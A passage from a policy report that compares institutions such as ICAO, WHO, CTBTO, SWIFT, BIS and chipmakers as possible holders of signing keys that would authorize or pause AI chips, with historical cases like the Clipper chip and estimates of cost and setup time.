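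Each country signs its own passports, and ICAO signs the Master List, a collection of the countries' top-level certificates, which are public keys with their owners' names attached. ICAO adds new certificates at key import ceremonies. It held 24 ceremonies in 2025, and at 13 of them a representative delivered the certificate in person in Montreal. ICAO issued a list of 597 certificates on 24 September 2026 and aims to update it every three months. The UN, which issues its own travel documents, certifies the key that ICAO uses to sign the list.

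ICAO's *Health Master List Policy and Procedure* (2021) describes some of the equipment used for a separate list of keys for vaccination and test certificates. ICAO keeps its top-level private key offline and its everyday signing key in a dedicated HSM. It replaces the signing key about every 12 months, so it gets far more practice at replacing keys than IANA does. Each certificate for the signing key lasts 15 months, which leaves about three months to fix a failed replacement.

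A Luxembourg state agency supplied the hardware and software for the list of vaccination keys. The full description of the equipment is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many people it takes to sign. That may be reasonable for vaccination keys, but a state is unlikely to let its AI chips depend on a key vault whose rules it can't read.

ICAO's passport key directory had no unplanned downtime in 2025. This is weak evidence that ICAO could meet a signing deadline, because border officers can keep using an old list if a new one is late. ICAO's security record is mixed. Hackers broke into its network in November 2016, and in January 2025 it confirmed the theft of about 42,000 job application records. There is no public sign that the attackers in either case reached the passport keys.

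ICAO's way of running the directory may be more useful to copy than its vaults. Participating countries nominate the members of a 15-person board, and ICAO's governing council appoints them, according to ICAO's *PKD Governance*. The board sets policy and manages the contract with the company that operates the system.

### The health certificate network

The WHO runs a similar directory for health records. Governments submit public keys, and the WHO vouches for them without seeing any patient's data. The WHO's *Global Digital Health Certification Network* traces its design to the European Union's system for COVID-19 certificates, which every EU member and 51 other countries and territories adopted.

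The WHO has a careful procedure for adding a country. Its *Onboarding Process* describes how staff verify the identity of anyone who may submit keys, using passports, fingerprints or something similar. Staff check each submission for the live system before signing the keys in a process isolated from any network, and a contractor also checks the submission. But the WHO needs this procedure only when a country joins or changes its keys, so it has no experience of signing every week.

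The network also has two weaknesses that would be serious for AI chips. The first is that countries submit their keys through GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and the International Criminal Court's experience suggests how quickly such a dependence can become a problem. The second is that the network's operation is subject to available resources, according to the WHO's *Framework for the Administration and Operations* (2023). The United States, long the WHO's largest government funder, left in January 2026, and the WHO had already cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth.

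### The nuclear test ban organization

The CTBTO is preparing to verify a worldwide ban on nuclear test explosions. At the end of 2025 it had 293 certified monitoring stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations detect tremors and sound waves or collect radioactive particles. They sign their data because a government accused of a test might claim that somebody had altered it. Local operators generate each station's key pair and request a certificate for it. They learned how to do this at a three-day course in Austria in April 2026, CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

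The stations' private keys are therefore scattered around the world. The most sensitive key is the one that signs the certificates. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how a monitoring organization whose members distrusted one another decided who should control such a key. The paper does not name the organization, but the details fit the CTBTO closely.

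The organization began the project in early 1999 and considered a threshold signature for the certificates, but researchers had recently shown that small groups of participants could forge signatures in some threshold schemes. Several member states also wanted to use DSA, an American algorithm that could sign but not encrypt, because they worried about exporting encryption technology. Nobody had a practical threshold version of DSA at the time. The organization settled for an administrative quorum, in which several operators had to approve each request before the certificate server signed it.

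An administrative quorum is weaker than a threshold signature because an intruder who took over the server could skip the approvals. FROST would now remove most of the original objections to threshold signatures. The organization's caution also added complexity, since it needed at least six contractors to specify the authentication system. Baltimore Technologies, the British company that supplied the certificate software, sold that business in 2003.

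The CTBTO has unusual experience of keeping equipment working in other countries. In 2025 it supported more than 130 stations and sent parts to 63 host countries. But although its secretariat opened in March 1997, it had immunity agreements in force with only 42 of its 89 host states by the end of 2025. It also can't ensure that stations keep sending data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that might have detected radioactive traces stopped transmitting, which digital signatures on the data could not prevent.

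The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is a civilian body, though weapons experts helped shape the field of test monitoring. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, published by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed security requirements for the system's keys. Rival states would probably ask about that history before trusting the CTBTO with keys for AI chips.

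### Nuclear inspectors and banks

The IAEA, which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons, is better suited to inspecting locked chips than to authorizing them. By 2018 it had about 1,400 surveillance cameras in nuclear facilities, and its newer models digitally sign their images. It knows how to design equipment that shows signs of tampering, install it in a suspicious state and go back to check it. Data-centre inspectors would have to do much the same. But the IAEA's cameras depend on the host's consent, and Iran removed 27 of them in June 2022.

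SWIFT carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 financial institutions and handles around 50 million messages on a typical day. Each customer has a certificate from SWIFT and signs with its own private key. No other candidate in the table has as much experience signing reliably at the speed per-chip licences would require.

Of the candidates, SWIFT also has the clearest record of yielding to sanctions. It is a Belgian cooperative without immunity, and it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian ones in 2022 under EU rules. In November 2018 it suspended some Iranian banks again after American pressure, even though the EU had forbidden European companies to comply with the American sanctions. An institution that held per-chip keys with SWIFT's legal position would probably end up enforcing the foreign policy of whichever government could hurt it most.

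The BIS, a bank for central banks, has much stronger legal protection. Treaties from the 1930s and an agreement with Switzerland shield its property, and its members include the central banks of the United States, China and Russia. It has experience meeting deadlines and guarding valuable assets. But it too suspended Russia's central bank in March 2022, so immunity from courts did not keep it out of the dispute. Central banks have the same strengths, but each belongs to one state, and their systems sometimes fail. In October 2020 a software fault stopped the euro area's main payment system for most of a working day.

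Anyone choosing three of these bodies would have to check where they are located, because three formally independent organisations could depend on only two host governments. The CTBTO and the IAEA share a complex of buildings in Vienna, and the WHO and the BIS are both in Switzerland. SWIFT's American operating centre is in Culpeper, Virginia, as is one of IANA's two vaults.

### The Clipper chip

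The US government once planned to divide secret keys for millions of chips between two institutions. In April 1993 the White House announced Clipper, a chip that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip would have its own secret key. The government would keep a copy so that police with a court order could listen in, and two agencies would each hold half of that copy. In February 1994 the government chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury to hold the halves.

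The procedure for making the keys resembled a modern key ceremony. Officers from the two agencies would meet in a secure room at Mykotronx, the California company that programmed the chips, and each would supply random numbers. A computer would use these to generate two 80-bit numbers for every chip. The unit key had a 1 wherever the two numbers differed and a 0 wherever they matched, so if one began 1011 and the other began 0110, the key began 1101. Nobody could learn anything about the key from one of the numbers alone. The officers would take the two sets back to their agencies on separate disks and lock them in safes.

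Each call carried an extra field with the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key, which the chip had encrypted with its unit key. Police who wanted to listen would read the serial number and send both agencies a written statement that they had legal authority, but not the court order. Each agency would release its number for that chip, and a special machine would combine the two numbers and decode the calls. The police were supposed to delete the unit key when their authority ran out.

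In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around the scheme without touching the agencies' safes. The receiving chip accepted a message only if the extra field passed a 16-bit check. A random field would pass one time in 65,536, and by trying one after another Blaze could find a fake in about 42 minutes on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police would have nothing to decode. The delay made the trick awkward for telephone calls, though not for stored messages. (The check on an ECDSA signature has no such weakness, because a random guess has practically no chance of passing.)

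By then customers had shown little interest. Clipper was voluntary, its encryption method was secret, and a foreign buyer had no reason to want a telephone that the U.S. government could tap. NIST received 320 public comments, nearly all of them hostile. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 Clipper telephone devices, but there were few other buyers. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore conceded that the government would consider alternatives, including key holders outside government.

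Nobody is known to have broken Clipper's arrangement for dividing the keys between two agencies. But hardly anyone ever depended on it, so it gives little evidence about whether the agencies could have run it well for years. Its political weakness was obvious at once, because both agencies answered to the president and a citizen who distrusted the president gained almost nothing from the division.

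Clipper's designers also had an easier job than an AI key holder would. If one agency had lost its disks, some wiretaps would have failed but the telephones would have kept working, whereas losing one share of an authorization key under the same two-of-two rule would stop the chips.

### National agencies and companies

National agencies and companies could also hold keys. None has the treaty immunity that the UN agencies have, although foreign courts generally can't seize a state's own property.

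| Candidate | Who has to approve a signature | How often it signs | Sites in several states | Independent of militaries | Record under pressure | What it would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National cryptographic agencies | At least two people, for the most sensitive keys | Constantly | Some | Often not | The NSA lost secrets in 2013 and 2016 | Trust among rivals |
| AI safety institutes | No comparable keys | Not part of their work | No | Mostly | Too new to have one | Everything |
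| Public certificate authorities | At least two trusted staff, for top-level keys | Many times a second | Some | Yes | Several lost browsers' trust | Legal protection |
| Commercial custodians | Usually a quorum | On demand | Often | Yes | One lost access to customers' money | Protection from sanctions and bankruptcy |
| Chipmakers | Rarely published | With each firmware release | Yes | No, they sell to militaries | Thieves published one company's keys | Independence from sales |

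The NSA probably has more experience guarding keys than any civilian body. It produces the codes that authenticate American nuclear orders. But it belongs to the Defense Department, so it would fail a requirement that the key holder be non-military. Its own secrets have also leaked. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a huge number of its documents in 2013, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools.

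Some national cryptographic agencies are civilian. Germany's BSI, which runs the top-level key for German passports, is under the interior ministry, though it grew out of an intelligence service's cipher office. Buterin asks for only one of the three bodies to be free of military ties, so the United States and China could each give a key to their own cryptographic agency, with a civilian body holding the third. Each country would then fully trust at least one key holder, which may matter more to them than partly trusting all three.

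AI safety institutes, by contrast, test what AI models can do, so they could help decide when to pause, but they don't run keys that other people's equipment depends on. Their powers are also modest. Britain's institute evaluates models by agreement with their developers, not by legal right (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The American institute is part of NIST, the agency that would have held half of every Clipper key, but that plan involved a different office and is more than 30 years old.

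*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how a network of these institutes might grow into an International AI Agency with inspectors. Building such institutions could take years or decades. The network doesn't include China, and a pause that didn't cover China's chips would be much less useful.

### Certificate authorities, custodians and chipmakers

Public certificate authorities vouch for websites. Industry rules require at least two trusted people to handle a top-level private key, and outside auditors check this every year. Let's Encrypt, an American nonprofit, issued more than a million certificates a day in early 2020 with 13 full-time staff. An organization that can do this could sign one message a week.

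Browser makers keep certificate authorities honest by withdrawing trust from those that misbehave, as they did with DigiNotar, and later with Symantec and Entrust. This would not work for AI chips, because a chip with a hardwired public key can't drop a bad signer. Even a well-run authority may be unable to enforce its own rules. In March 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug that affected about three million certificates and was supposed to revoke them all within days. It left more than a million in place at the deadline because revoking them would have broken too many websites. A key holder ordered to stop the world's AI chips would face much greater pressure not to act.

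Commercial custodians, which store cryptocurrency for investors, have experience with using quorums, dividing keys and defending against determined thieves. But some have failed at basic safekeeping. Prime Trust, a licensed custodian in Nevada, lost access to a wallet and then spent about $76 million of customers' money on cryptocurrency to cover withdrawals, according to state regulators, who took it over in 2023. A custodian that lost an authorization key could not buy a replacement. Custodians also have to obey sanctions, and a bankruptcy court might treat their equipment as an asset to sell.

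Chipmakers already sign firmware, and they will hold some of the important keys in any scheme. If those keys leak, they can be hard to replace. In 2023 thieves stole and published data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, including private keys for a startup check built into Intel processors. The matching public keys were fixed in the hardware of more than 100 MSI products, so MSI could not simply replace them.

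Petrie wants outsiders to review the chips' licensing system because a manufacturer would prefer to keep costs low and avoid disturbing its customers. A bribed employee might also add a backdoor. If the same company held the authorization key, one corrupt group could compromise both the licensing system and the key. The company would also lose sales every week of a pause, which would give it a financial reason to sign authorizations when its job was to refuse.

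### Should the body that decides also sign?

The simplest arrangement would be a political body whose member states vote on whether the chips may run and whose own staff sign the authorizations. A stop order could not get lost between two institutions, and it would be harder for an impostor to forge. But a state that gained control of the body's director would also control the key.

Alternatively, the political body could instruct a technical custodian. The DNS root worked this way until October 2016. The US Commerce Department had to approve each change to the root zone, and Verisign then made it, so neither needed the other's expertise.

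Dividing the work between a political body and a custodian also helps when chips have hardwired keys. The political body would sign its orders with its own keys, and it would probably lose a few because diplomats travel and change jobs. But the chips wouldn't need to store those keys, so if one were stolen, the custodian could stop accepting it the same day. Only the custodian's key would be impossible to replace, and it could stay in a vault, away from the political body.

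Separating the custodian from the political body that gives it orders does not necessarily make a wrongful signature less likely. Suppose that each year attackers have a 2 percent chance of subverting the custodian and a 2 percent chance of getting a false order out of the political body. If the custodian obeys every order that looks genuine, the total risk is nearly 4 percent, because attackers can use either route. Dividing the work is safer than giving it to a single body only if the custodian can recognise and refuse some bad orders.

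The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) failed to block a coerced order in March 1939. Days after German troops occupied Prague, Czechoslovakia's central bank ordered the BIS to move 23 tonnes of gold to an account of the German central bank. The Czechoslovak bank's directors had signed under duress, but the BIS carried out the order because the signatures were genuine and the form was correct.

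A custodian with more discretion can find itself unable to act. Starting in 2019, the Bank of England held on to about 31 tonnes of Venezuela's gold for years while English courts considered which of two rival boards had the right to instruct it. A similar delay over AI chips would amount to a decision, because the chips would either stop or keep running during the dispute.

Fixed rules would be better than discretion. The custodian could obey a stop order as soon as it had authenticated it. An order to end a pause could require a larger majority and delivery in person by representatives of several states, and take effect only after two weeks. A group that had taken hostages or captured a capital would find these conditions very hard to meet, while an honest majority would be delayed by only two weeks.

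The founders of a new body would still have to choose whether it both decides and signs or only signs. The founding treaty could put the sites in the right countries, exempt the body's work from sanctions and list the successors. But the body would have no record of working under pressure, and states might spend years arguing over who runs it.

For a broadcast scheme, the most promising arrangement is probably a political body that instructs several small custodians. Each custodian could be a new unit inside an organisation that already has legal immunity, such as ICAO or the BIS, and use procedures copied from IANA. The host organisation would provide legal protection and a payroll but have no say over the chips. ICAO already has a similar separation, since it lets a separate board and an outside contractor run its passport directory. A per-chip scheme is harder to divide this way because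 the deciding body would have to pass thousands of individual decisions to the custodians each day, and an intruder could hide a few false ones among them.

### What it would cost and how long it would take

Comparable operations have been cheap, apart from the CTBTO, which spends most of its money on monitoring.

| Operation | Yearly cost | Time to get started |
|---|---|---|
| DNS root key | Part of IANA's budget of roughly $10 million | 12 months from the US government's decision to the first ceremony in June 2010 |
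| ICAO's passport directory | $1.9 million in 2026 | 12 months from contract to launch of its new system |
| Let's Encrypt | $3.35 million in early 2020 | 28 months from its founding to its first certificate |
| Clipper key storage | $16 million, on a 1994 estimate, after $14 million to set up | 10 months just to name the two agencies |
| CTBTO | About $130 million, for everything it does | 6 months from the treaty's opening for signature to a working secretariat |

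The ICAO figure is the sum of two charges in ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026). ICAO's own budget for the directory is $771,400, and each of 104 active participants pays $11,212.50 towards the operator. ICAO signed the contract for the new system in March 2025 and completed an acceptance test that November. The system launched on 27 March 2026, according to ATC News' *New ICAO border system will enhance security and process travellers faster* (2026).

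A broadcast key holder would cost more than the passport directory, mainly because of wages, which would be about $4.5 million a year for 30 employees. If premises, equipment, audits and travel cost as much again, which is a guess, the total would be $9 million a year, or $27 million for three key holders. Split among as many states as belong to ICAO's directory, that would be about $250,000 each per year. The $27 million is about 8 percent of what the owners of a million idle chips might lose in one week of a pause. Even if the true cost were five times as high, money would not be the main obstacle.

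The equipment for signing per-chip licences would not cost much more. If an HSM makes 1,000 signatures a second, two billion licences a day would take 24 of them, or perhaps 60 with spares and a second site. At $30,000 each, 60 would cost $1.8 million. Deciding who deserves a licence costs far more. The US export-control agency handled about 38,000 licence applications in 2023 and had a budget of $191 million, although that also paid for investigations. A worldwide chip regulator would need offices, inspectors and lawyers on at least that scale.

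Setting up a custodian inside an existing organisation would probably take 12 to 18 months after the states agree, judging by the DNS root and ICAO's new directory. A new body might need two or three years. The states should add a year of rehearsals, in which each custodian publishes a signed test message every week. If a custodian misses a week, outsiders will notice before any chip depends on that custodian.

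The chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms to meter a chip's work would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the public keys are hardwired, though, the custodians have to create the key pairs before the factory makes the first chips. They would need secure vaults by the end of the development period, but would not have to sign authorizations on schedule until the chips went on sale.

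A custodian could therefore be ready in time if the states chose it when the engineers started work. Choosing it could take much longer. The CTBTO has had a working secretariat since 1997, yet the test ban treaty is still not in force because all 44 states on a fixed list must ratify it. States that want working key holders within a few years should let the agreement take effect with whichever states are ready, so that no single country can delay it by failing to ratify.
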